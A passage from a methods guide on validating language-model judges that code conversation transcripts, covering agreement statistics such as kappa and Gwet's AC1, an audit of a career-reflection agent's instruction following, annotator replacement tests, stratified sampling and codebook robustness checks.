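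A model that scores high on one of these tests may not follow other instructions as well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced a newer test called IFBench, found that most models overfit to the small set of constraints in existing tests and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. Programs also check all 58 types of constraint in IFBench. For other kinds of instruction, researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), programs score IFEval and IFBench, while a language model scores FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and situation.

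### An audit of a career-reflection agent

Real system prompts mix instructions that a program can check with instructions about manner. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) measured how well a deployed agent followed both kinds. In an earlier randomized trial, young adults reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a survey. Those who talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

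The trial ran first with students and then with a national online sample. In between, the team rewrote the prompt, changing the agent's role from facilitator to conversation partner. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns from 185 participants across 687 sessions.

Their codebook listed nine things that an agent's turn might do:

- ask an open question
- ask a closed question
- restate or interpret what the participant said
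- validate, which covered praise and reassurance, even a brief "Great"
- challenge
- give advice
- manage the task
- ask the participant to settle on a choice
- stack questions, which meant asking for two or more distinct answers

A turn could have several of these codes. For participants' turns, coders chose one category, such as exploring or committing, marked any insight, and rated the certainty of the wording from 1 to 5.

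Challenge was the hardest code to apply, because the agent had to be the one to raise the doubt. Asking how a participant would adapt if their posts got little attention was a challenge, unless the participant had already raised that problem. If the agent only asked them to say more about their own worry, that was a follow-up question. A regex can't make this distinction, because the same words could be either.

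Two people practised on 40 turns, revised the codebook, and then independently coded 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns, each shown with the two turns before it. Kappa was at least 0.65 for 10 of the 12 codes and ratings, but only 0.54 for insight and 0.34 for challenge.

### How the annotators qualified

Nepal and colleagues then tested four language models as judges. For each code, the answer key included only the turns on which both people agreed, 86% to 96% of the total. A model qualified if its kappa against this key was no more than 0.05 below the kappa between the two people. The researchers set this rule before seeing any scores, and preferred to use one mid-priced model, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, wherever it qualified. It coded everything except challenge and insight, which Claude Sonnet 5 coded. However, an appendix gives a stricter rule, that a model had to match or exceed human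 agreement. Under that rule, the chosen models would have failed on insight (0.50, against 0.54 between the two people) and open questions (0.87, against 0.90).

The answer key favours the annotators, but models were not penalised for misjudging turns on which two trained people disagreed, which are often the hardest. The human kappas include those turns, so the rule compares scores on different sets of turns. The rule is also easiest to meet where people disagree most. For challenge, a kappa of 0.29 would have been enough, so Gemini Flash would have qualified with 0.32.

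Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85 on challenge, far above that bar, but on very few positive cases. Another statistic in the paper implies that the human coders agreed on 93 of 100 turns. Together with their kappa of 0.34, this implies that both coders marked challenge on only about two turns. If the key had three challenges among 93 turns, an annotator whose only error was one false alarm would score 0.85. The other three models scored between 0.20 and 0.39, so the results for challenge depend heavily on Sonnet 5's score on those few cases.

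### What the agent did

The table compares some of the instructions with the agent's behaviour.

| Instruction | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | National | 72% of replies complied |
| Follow the scripted ending | Both | 97% of student sessions and 98% of national ones |
| Ask one question at a time | Student | 39% of turns stacked questions |
| Collect at least 15 responses | Student | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
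| Don't "automatically validate everything" | National | Validation in 51.7% of turns |
| Summarise occasionally | National | Restatement in 84% of turns |
| Ask "gently challenging" questions | National | Challenge in 1.2% of turns |

Challenge was just as rare in the student version, at 1.1%, although that prompt had no instruction to challenge. Nepal and colleagues call this comparison the cleanest evidence in the paper, and it is convincing evidence that the instruction had little or no effect on the behaviour as they defined it. The exact rates are less certain, because they validated their annotators only on the national version, and a broader definition of challenge would include more turns. At least one of the two human coders marked challenge on about nine of the 100 turns. The person who wrote "gently challenging" may also have meant probing questions, which the codebook counts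 as ordinary follow-ups.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules it could be graded on and none about how to behave, though they acknowledge that it also broke some countable rules, such as the minimum of 15 responses. The results on praise are less clear than their conclusion suggests. Validation fell from 84% of turns in the student version to 52% in the national one, whose prompt warned against it more strongly. The participants also differed, so the wording may not have caused the drop, but the data don't show that the instruction had no effect.

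Whether 51.7% breaks the rule is also debatable. The agent did not validate everything, and about 40% of the validation codes in the human sample were for brief markers such as "Great". The timing of the praise is better evidence that it was automatic. The agent validated 48% to 57% of the time whether the participant had just explored an option, described a difficulty, revised a plan or typed a minimal answer. The rate rose to 67% after a commitment. So the praise depended little on what participants said, which a simple count would not show.

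Question stacking shows that some rules are harder to check by counting than they look. An agent can use one question mark to ask what someone will do, when they will finish and what might get in the way. A program that counts question marks would pass this, whereas the annotator could count the three answers it calls for.

Only one of 32 associations between the agent's behaviour and participants' outcomes survived correction for multiple tests. Participants whom the agent more often asked to make a decision ended the national study with more career doubt (standardized coefficient 0.25, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.36). However, the agent usually asked again when someone hesitated, so indecision may have caused both the extra requests and the later doubt. The smaller student study found an association in the same direction, but it was not significant. Praise had no detectable link to any outcome.

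### When a word count hides the order of events

The audit also compares word counts with utterance ratings. The original trial measured participants' language as a whole and found, puzzlingly, that those who talked with the agent used both more tentative and more certain language. The turn-by-turn ratings may explain this. Average certainty fell slightly in the middle of a session but rose overall, from 4.11 on the first turn to 4.32 on the last. A total for the whole conversation would include both the hedging and the later confidence. Nepal and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since the two methods measure different things.

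For another comparison, the researchers nevertheless counted hedging words in the short reflections that participants in both groups wrote after each activity, because they had validated the certainty ratings only for turns in a conversation. They found no significant difference between the groups. A crude measure can be preferable when it applies equally to both groups and the subtler one has not been tested on half the data.

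### When rates agree but labels don't

Parikh also searched the transcripts of the 60 models under pressure for simple strings, without a judge. Across models, the rate of self-reference strings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the coded rate of self-citation. For empathy strings and coded empathy, the correlation was 0.71.

These correlations make it less likely that the coders invented the differences between models. They don't show that string matching and the coders identified the same transcripts. The table gives a hypothetical example with three models and ten transcripts from each.

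| Model | Marked by coders | Marked by string search | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The rates correlate perfectly, yet the two methods never agree on a positive transcript. This could happen if a model that often names feelings in its own words also uses stock phrases such as "I understand" in other conversations. The correlation would also stay the same if the string search found exactly half as many cases for every model. Testing accuracy would require comparing the labels for each transcript or, for a judge of utterances, each utterance.

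### Choosing rules, a judge or both

Rules are enough when the instruction concerns the form of the words. A program can check whether Dana's replies stay under 30 words or contain the name of her medication, and a judge would only add cost and errors. Rules can also work for a topic with a distinctive vocabulary, such as the materials in the dialysis project. In that case, someone should first rate a random sample of utterances the rules did not match, because misses are hard to find any other way.

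A language model judge is the better choice when a rating depends on context, irony, whose opinion is expressed or who raised an idea first. The first three matter for rating doubt, and the fourth matters for rating challenge. If the rules need dozens of patterns and exceptions, the list has probably become harder to understand than a written definition. A judge's ratings still need to be checked against human labels. If nobody can do that, reporting a plain word count as a word count is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

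Having a regex pick out likely utterances and a judge rate only those saves money. The judge can then reject "I don't doubt that a walk will help", but it never receives "I still lay awake" because the regex doesn't pick it out. If the regex finds 60% of true cases, nCoder's average on new lines, and the judge recognises 90% of those, together they find 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% and miss nearly half of the expressions of doubt.

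It is safer to run both the regex patterns and the judge on every utterance and read the utterances on which they disagree. Cai and colleagues tested a version of this with a small neural network in place of a judge. They removed patterns at random from their full regex lists, trained the network on the labels from the shortened lists, and treated the full lists as correct. Of all the utterances that the shortened lists left unmarked, 3% to 8% were misses. Of the unmarked utterances that the network marked as positive, 12% to 52% were misses, so a researcher reading these would find missing patterns much faster. But they contained only about 2% to 17% of all misses. A current language model might find more, because it has not been trained on the shortened list's mistakes.

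Language models can also write the rules. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote rules to extract the values that medical calculators need from clinical notes. Its regexes and short Python programs were both about 96% precise, but the regexes found 86.0% of the values and the programs found 91.4%. A set of regexes written with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, did slightly better overall than those programs, so performance depended on the model as well as the rule format. Once written, such rules run without a model, and anyone can inspect them.

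When only the judge finds doubt, Dana may be looking at an indirect expression of doubt or a false alarm. When only the regex finds it, the utterance may contain a negation, or the judge may have missed a case.

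## How much agreement with human raters is enough?

Reading the utterances on which two methods disagree shows what kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Researchers usually estimate how many it makes by having people rate a sample and reporting how well the judge agrees with them. Some also set a pass mark. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required a prompt to have a kappa above 0.61, the conventional lower limit of "substantial" agreement, before it could advance to the main test. No single pass mark suits every construct, because kappa depends on how common the construct is and how good the human raters are, as well as on the judge.

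### When almost every answer is no

Suppose a person and a judge each rate the same 100 utterances for doubt, and few of them express any.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Person: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

If two raters each say yes to 5 of 100 utterances, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of them by chance. If they actually agree on 94, kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

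Some researchers consider this penalty too harsh and prefer statistics that depend less on prevalence. Prevalence-adjusted kappa always sets chance agreement at one half, so its value here is 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes ratings. Chance agreement is then 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93.

A judge that answers no to everything is a useful test of these statistics:

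| Statistic | Judge in the table | Judge that always says no |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The judge that never finds doubt scores better on the first three statistics. The last row gives the proportion of both raters' yes ratings that went to utterances they both rated yes, here (2 + 2)/(5 + 5). This equals F1, and it's the most informative figure in the table for a rare construct.

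Kappa has its own weakness, which is that it can fall when positive items are rare even if the judge is just as accurate. The lecture slides *IAA in the LLM Era* (2025) hold raw agreement at 0.82 and vary the prevalence. Kappa is 0.64 when half of the items are positive, 0.39 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are. These figures match a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82 at every prevalence. A judge that is right only 70% of the time would reach a kappa of 0.40 if half of the items were positive. Comparing kappas between a rare construct and a common one is therefore unsafe.

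Tang and colleagues ran into this problem with a procedure they call Smart Coder. GPT-4.1 scored interviews with maths teachers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they showed each of four ideas. For one of these, covariance (how two quantities change together), raw agreement with the experts was 0.93, AC1 was 0.97 and kappa was 0.20. When a majority vote over ten runs replaced the single run, kappa rose to 0.49. With 60 interviews, the change in raw agreement from 0.93 to 0.97 amounts to only two more matches. (The usual formula for AC1 cannot give a value above raw agreement, so the 0.97 must come from a variant, perhaps one that gives partial credit for near misses, or from an error.)

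Tang and colleagues recommend reading several indices together. Publishing the four counts would be even more useful, because readers can calculate every statistic above from them. The counts also show how little evidence there may be about the yes ratings. If the judge in the example had found one more of the person's five cases, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.37.

### A judge of simulated patients

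A lot can depend on a small human study, as it does for the prompt-to-line consistency score of Abdulhai and colleagues. This score is the share of a speaker's utterances that the judge rates as consistent with the speaker's prompt. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B. Two other scores measured whether an utterance conflicted with the speaker's earlier ones, and whether the speaker could answer multiple-choice questions about its own background.

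To validate the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 30 people online and asked them 75 questions, each about one line of a conversation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The researchers counted 1 to 3 as inconsistent and 4 to 6 as consistent, so ratings of 4 and 6 count as agreement, but ratings of 3 and 4 do not.

The human raters saw the conversation so far, but the prompt-to-line judge was given each line in isolation. In one example, Ethan works at a brewery in Wisconsin, according to his background, but he tells his chat partner he works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge flags the contradiction. Two replies later, Ethan says he joined "the non-profit" through a mentor. The judge accepts this as a sign of his love of conservation, but anyone who had read the earlier reply would recognise the invented job.

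The judge's instructions may also have varied. In the published prompt, "yes" means a line contradicts the background, but in the printed therapy examples the judge writes "yes" for consistent lines.

The table shows how much the judge agrees with people on prompt-to-line consistency, and how much people agree with each other on the same type of dialogue. The kappas are Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

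| Dialogues | Judge and people: agreement | Kappa | Between people: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 74.6% | 0.504 | 71.3% | 0.213 |
| Education | 90.0% | 0.697 | 70.8% | 0.242 |
| Mental health | 88.2% | 0.453 | 74.9% | 0.259 |

The paper's text puts the average kappa across all three scores at 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 between people, but its tables give 0.552 and 0.303. The tables are more credible, because 0.063 is lower than every kappa between people that they list. As of February 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues had posted only the October 2025 version of the preprint, and their project page repeats the averages from the text.

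In the tables, the multiple-choice score in open-ended chat has a raw agreement of 49.6% and a kappa of 0.504. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement on the same pairs of ratings, so the two columns must be based on different comparisons.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than human raters. They used prompt-to-line consistency to train a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, as a simulated speaker. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.98 in open-ended chat, from 0.82 to 0.99 in education and from 0.66 to 0.90 in mental health. By these figures, the share of inconsistent utterances fell by 95%, 97% and 72%, much more than the "over 55%" in the abstract. That number is closer to the relative rise in consistency for open-ended chat, 58.5%. Two other training methods lowered the score of the simulated patients in mental health, to 0.56 and 0.34.

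All of these scores come from the judge that supplied the reward. Thirty of the 75 questions in the human study concerned trained speakers. Abdulhai and colleagues say the answers corroborate the improvement, but they don't report separate figures for those 30 questions.

They also acknowledge that the score may penalise reasonable changes in a speaker. One simulated patient, a construction manager who hides his feelings, admits after several questions that he is afraid of "getting exposed". The judge rates this as inconsistent, though a therapist might call it progress. When GPT-4o mini rated the trained speakers on other qualities, the patients scored 40% for adaptivity, the chat partners 72% and the students 75%. Without the same ratings for untrained patients, it's unclear whether training made the patients more rigid.

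### Why a judge can match people better than they match each other

Suppose each person rates an utterance correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with a person 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time. In this case, the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other because it makes fewer errors.

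The same figures could arise if everyone were responding to the wrong thing. Suppose people and the judge both tend to mark a reply as doubtful when it sounds gloomy, and people follow this cue 80% of the time while the judge follows it 95% of the time. Agreement is again 68% between two people and 77% between the judge and a person. But on gloomy replies that express no doubt, people are wrong 80% of the time and the judge 95%. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot show that the judge is more correct.

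The judge also has an advantage if researchers compare it with a majority vote but compare people only with each other. Under the first set of assumptions, the majority of three people is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate person would agree with that majority about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for two individuals. If Abdulhai and colleagues compared the judge with a majority of the raters, part of the gap between their kappas of 0.453 and 0.259 comes from this advantage. Comparing the judge and each person with the same set of other people is fairer.

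### Did the raters see the judge's evidence?

High agreement can also mean that the human ratings were not independent. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged each response against short pass-or-fail criteria. To check the judge, 11 online workers gave 869 ratings of 216 responses. Kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the workers and 0.56 between workers. Xiong and colleagues describe the judge as statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator.

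However, the workers "saw the judge's textual evidence". If this means the transcript the judge had read, the design is fair, since the workers and the judge had the same information. If it means the judge's reasons or the passages it cited, these may have swayed the workers towards the judge's ratings.

That would favour the judge by raising its agreement with people more than their agreement with one another. Suppose any two raters, whether people or the judge, agree on 70% of utterances. Each person then sees the judge's reasons and adopts its rating on a random 30% of utterances. Agreement between the judge and a person rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. Agreement between two people rises only to 0.73, because they gain only where both adopt the judge's rating. The judge now looks better than an additional rater, although its ratings haven't changed.

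Raters should work without seeing the judge's labels or reasons. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that having people review a model's labels on subjective tasks can affect both evaluations of the model and later analyses. In their preregistered experiment with 350 annotators, the model's suggestions didn't make the work faster.

### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

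Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with individual raters into a formal test. It works as follows:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 utterances.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana. For each utterance, the researcher calculates what share of the other people agree with the judge and what share agree with Ana.
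3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as large as Ana's, and Ana gets a point if hers is at least as large as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie. The researcher averages the points over all utterances.
4. A t-test checks whether the judge's average is significantly higher than Ana's average minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects the results for multiple tests.
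6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge matches the other raters better than Ana does on 12 of 100 utterances, Ana matches them better on 8, and the two tie on 80. The judge then averages 0.92 and Ana 0.88. That difference isn't significant on its own, but the judge wins easily with an allowance of 0.1.

The allowance causes trouble when a construct is rare. Suppose three people all find doubt in the same five of 100 utterances. A judge that labels every utterance as free of doubt averages 0.95, and each person averages 1.00. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge only has to score significantly above 0.90, and it does (p ≈ 0.012). It therefore beats all three people without finding any of the doubt. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a study of a rare construct would need.

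Parikh ran the standard test, with an allowance of 0.1, on the six model coders from the study of 60 models under pressure. Four passed against the three people's original labels, and each of those four beat all three people. No single model passed against the adjudicated labels, though the models' combined label still beat two of the three people.

The models' labels were the same in both tests, but in the second, adjudication had brought the people's labels closer together. Whichever person Parikh set aside therefore matched the other two more closely and was harder for a model to outperform. The first result thus shows only that four models could stand in for lightly trained coders who often disagreed. The second test was stricter, but partly artificially so, because the closer agreement came from one person's rulings.

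The test also requires the same people to rate every utterance, which is often impractical in crowdsourcing. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of utterances with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha between people is 0.60, it has to stay above 0.56. Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that always says no fails this test. Replacing one of the three people who agree perfectly with that judge reduces alpha from 1.00 to 0.48.

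Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when passing with any of up to five methods counted, but that figure is probably optimistic, because the same items were used to compare the methods and to determine whether a model passed. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one text dataset, and none passed on persuasion, where replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

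One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were as accurate as people. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right; their average accuracy here was 94%. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect an error that people share, as in the example of gloomy replies.

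About 100 items are often enough, but yes-or-no labels require more. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when alpha between people is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. A judge can also pass overall but fail to represent a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

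### When more than one answer is reasonable

All of these comparisons assume that each rater has one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues question this assumption for ratings whose instructions are open to interpretation. The usual design, called forced choice, requires a rater to select one option. They instead have the rater select every reasonable option, which may include both yes and no.

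If ten people split six to four in favour of doubt on Dana's "I've got a drawer full of those", the split could have different causes:

| Options that raters find reasonable | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes | 0 | 6 |
| Only no | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 0 |

In case A, all ten people can see both readings but have to pick one, so they would all accept a judge's answer of no. In case B, six of the ten would call that answer wrong. Kappa treats the two cases alike because it uses only the forced choices.

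The second kind of question takes more effort to answer, and some raters may select both options to avoid a decision. A researcher could limit the extra work by asking it only about utterances on which people disagree. If most of those utterances resemble case A, rewriting the definition may help more than improving the judge. For example, the researcher could specify in the construct prompt whether a hint at earlier failures counts as doubt when the client also agrees to the plan.

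### Can a reliability coefficient replace human labels?

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use statistics that don't need them. One example is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how well the yes-or-no items of a test hang together. Suppose a judge checks each client's session against ten signs of doubt. KR-20 is high if clients who show one sign tend to show the others too. A standardised version depends only on the number of items, K, and the average correlation between them, r:

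K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows by example that such a coefficient may reflect the items and answers more than the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Zhu had decided which claims to include, so the correct ratings were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its outputs were usable.

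KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's ratings and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would also have scored about 0.52, so this value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. It was low mainly because the correct ratings for different claims were only weakly correlated. Their average correlation was 0.098, which for ten claims gives a KR-20 of 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) ≈ 0.52.

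Zhu points out that the close match was partly luck. The judge got 4.7% of its ratings wrong. KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47 if those errors had been independent, but they were clustered, which raised it. In simulations at the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in their number of claims. KR-20 was slightly higher for a judge with 20% errors than for one with 10% (0.457 against 0.451) because the less accurate judge rated a more varied set of answers.

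Zhu tested one judge on one set of answers, but a single counterexample is enough to show that KR-20 can't be read as a measure of the judge. The error rates were much more informative. They showed that the judge was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Calculating those rates requires correct labels. When at least some items have correct labels, Zhu recommends reporting any coefficient like KR-20 next to its value on those labels.

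### Choosing the utterances that people rate

Every figure in this section depends on which utterances people rate. Suppose a judge rates whether each of 10,000 utterances expresses doubt, and marks 400 yes. A random sample of 200 would include only about eight of those 400, too few to estimate how often the judge's yes ratings are right. A better sample is stratified by the judge's label, for example with 100 utterances marked yes and 100 marked no.

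Suppose people then confirm 80 of the 100 yes ratings and find doubt in three of the 100 utterances marked no. Yes ratings make up half the sample but only 4% of all ratings, so the researcher has to reweight it. Each sampled yes stands for 400/100 = 4 utterances and each sampled no for 9,600/100 = 96. The judge therefore found about 80 × 4 = 320 cases of doubt and missed about 3 × 96 = 288.

| | Without weights | With weights |
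|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Without weights, the judge seems to find nearly every case of doubt, but it misses almost half. The weighted sensitivity is also very uncertain because it depends on only three utterances. The 95% interval for three in 100 is about 1% to 8.5%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.76. A researcher who cares about missed cases should therefore have people rate more of the utterances marked no than of those marked yes. The same counts can later help correct the estimated rate of doubt.

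If the judge rates several constructs, each needs its own sample, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement on one of them. In the main test by Tang and colleagues, kappa was 0.49 across the four ideas but 0.24 for one of them, the understanding of quantities. Sampling a few utterances from each of many conversations is better than sampling many from a few, because the judge's errors tend to be similar within a conversation. Confidence intervals should account for this by resampling whole conversations, much as Zhu resampled whole questions.

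Finally, the utterances used for the reported figures should not be used to write the construct prompt. Tang and colleagues compared prompts on five interviews and chose one that had a kappa of 0.74 with the experts. The same prompt reached 0.49 on 60 interviews they had set aside. Five interviews is a very small sample, so chance may explain much of the drop, but choosing a prompt by its score also favours prompts that happen to suit those interviews. If a researcher revises the prompt after reading the disagreements in the test set, that set becomes development data, and the revised prompt needs a new test set.

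## Does the judge apply the stated instruction or something that goes with it?

A judge that responds to gloom instead of doubt, like the one in the earlier example, can give ratings that closely match careful human labels, because doubtful replies tend to sound gloomy. Researchers call this kind of substitute a shortcut.

Suppose people find doubt in 40 of 100 replies. Of those 40, 36 sound gloomy, and so do 6 of the other 60. A judge that marks every gloomy reply as doubtful agrees with people on 90 of the 100 replies and has a kappa of 0.79. Suppose the next study simulates clients who are depressed but trust their counsellors. If half of their replies are gloomy and none express doubt, the judge will wrongly mark half of the replies as doubtful.

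The first sample did contain a clue, since all ten disagreements were over replies that showed gloom or doubt but not both. But such disagreements would not appear if the human raters took the same shortcut as the judge. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. People and a model can evidently agree because they make the same mistake, though the parallel is loose because the task was prediction rather than coding.

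### Shared words and familiar labels

Word overlap is another shortcut. In an experiment Pita recounts, researchers trained several models, including BERT, to judge entailment, then tested them on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words but neither entailed the other. "The client doubted the counsellor" and "The counsellor doubted the client" would be such a pair. Accuracy fell below 10%, whereas guessing would have given 50%.

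Those models were much weaker than today's, but models that follow written instructions make a similar error. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had the open model Mistral-7B apply political scientists' codebooks to news reports and party manifestos. The model labelled one article RALLY, apparently because the word "rally" was in the first sentence, though the article fitted the definition of a demonstration. It also applied a label for support of welfare to a sentence about education funding, although the codebook explicitly excluded education funding from that label.

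A judge may also rely on the everyday meaning of a label. One codebook that Halterman and Keith discuss counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, and another excludes them. A model that used its own idea of a protest would label these rallies the same way under both codebooks, so it could be right under only one.

There is some evidence that models carry their own definitions into a task. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to the official definitions of six datasets. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition labelled that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets). The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the official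 definition, which should have made the model's own definition matter less. However, some other difference between the models may explain the correlation.

### Tests that change the codebook

If a judge applies its instructions, its labels should change when the meaning of the instructions changes and stay the same when only the presentation does. Halterman and Keith proposed seven tests, several of which use this idea:

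| Test | What the researcher does | Needs human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Checks that every answer is a label from the codebook | No |
| Definition recovery | Asks for the label of a definition copied from the codebook | No |
| Codebook examples | Asks for the labels of examples copied from the codebook | No |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the categories and checks that the answers stay the same | No |
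| Exclusion rule | Adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and adds an elephant to the text | Yes |
| Generic names | Replaces the label names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Yes |
| Swapped names | Attaches each label name to a different definition | Yes |

The first four tests take little effort and can rule out a poor model before anyone labels any texts. Three of the four open models that Halterman and Keith tried did well on the first three tests, but all four models were sensitive to the order of the categories.

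Passing the first three tests is weak evidence that a model applies the definitions, because matching a passage to an identical one in the prompt is much easier than applying a definition to a new case. The order test mainly measures reliability, so a judge that rated how gloomy an utterance was, rather than whether it reflected the instruction, could pass the test perfectly.

The exclusion test is more demanding. The researcher runs all four combinations of codebook and text, with and without the exclusion rule and with and without the elephant. The model must answer correctly in all four cases, rejecting the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present. The two models that reached this stage did poorly. They also did worse with generic or swapped label names, which suggests that they relied on what the names usually mean.

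He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, applied similar tests to a codebook that requires close reading. The correct label for a hunger strike is THREATEN when an activist announces it, PROTEST when the activist carries it out, and YIELD when the activist ends it after negotiations. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) reached an average F1 of 0.457 with label names alone and 0.633 with added definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

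But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in this fuller codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the label changes that corrected errors roughly balanced those that introduced them. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect of category order.

### Attaching definitions to different labels

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the swapped-names test more closely in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They used the same three datasets as Halterman and Keith: reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. In each codebook, they moved every definition to a different label. In Dana's case, the prompt might define ACCEPTS as "Dana expresses doubt about the plan", and a judge that follows the prompt should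 label her doubtful replies ACCEPTS.

The table shows how often Mistral-7B chose the label that now had the matching definition, and how often it kept the dataset's original label. Each row averages ten rearrangements of the definitions, with 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Followed new definition | Kept original label | Chose another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
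| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The protest codebook has eight labels, so a model that picked one at random would follow the new definition 12.5% of the time. By that standard, Mistral-7B showed no sign of following it. The Pakistan results are harder to interpret. With the ordinary codebook, adding definitions to the label names had raised Mistral-7B's F1 on this dataset from about 0.44 to 0.55, so the definitions had some effect. When the definitions contradicted the names, the model most often chose a label that neither supported. It seems to have taken the definitions into account but failed to resolve their conflict with the names.

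Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, can raise accuracy without making the model better at following the definitions it is given. Halterman and Keith had found that it raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan dataset from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, and ordinary accuracy improved in all six cases. But when they reassigned the definitions, these models kept the original labels 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one case, by 2 points, and less often in two. They had learned to reproduce the old labels, so fine-tuning helps only if the researcher wants to keep the old definitions.

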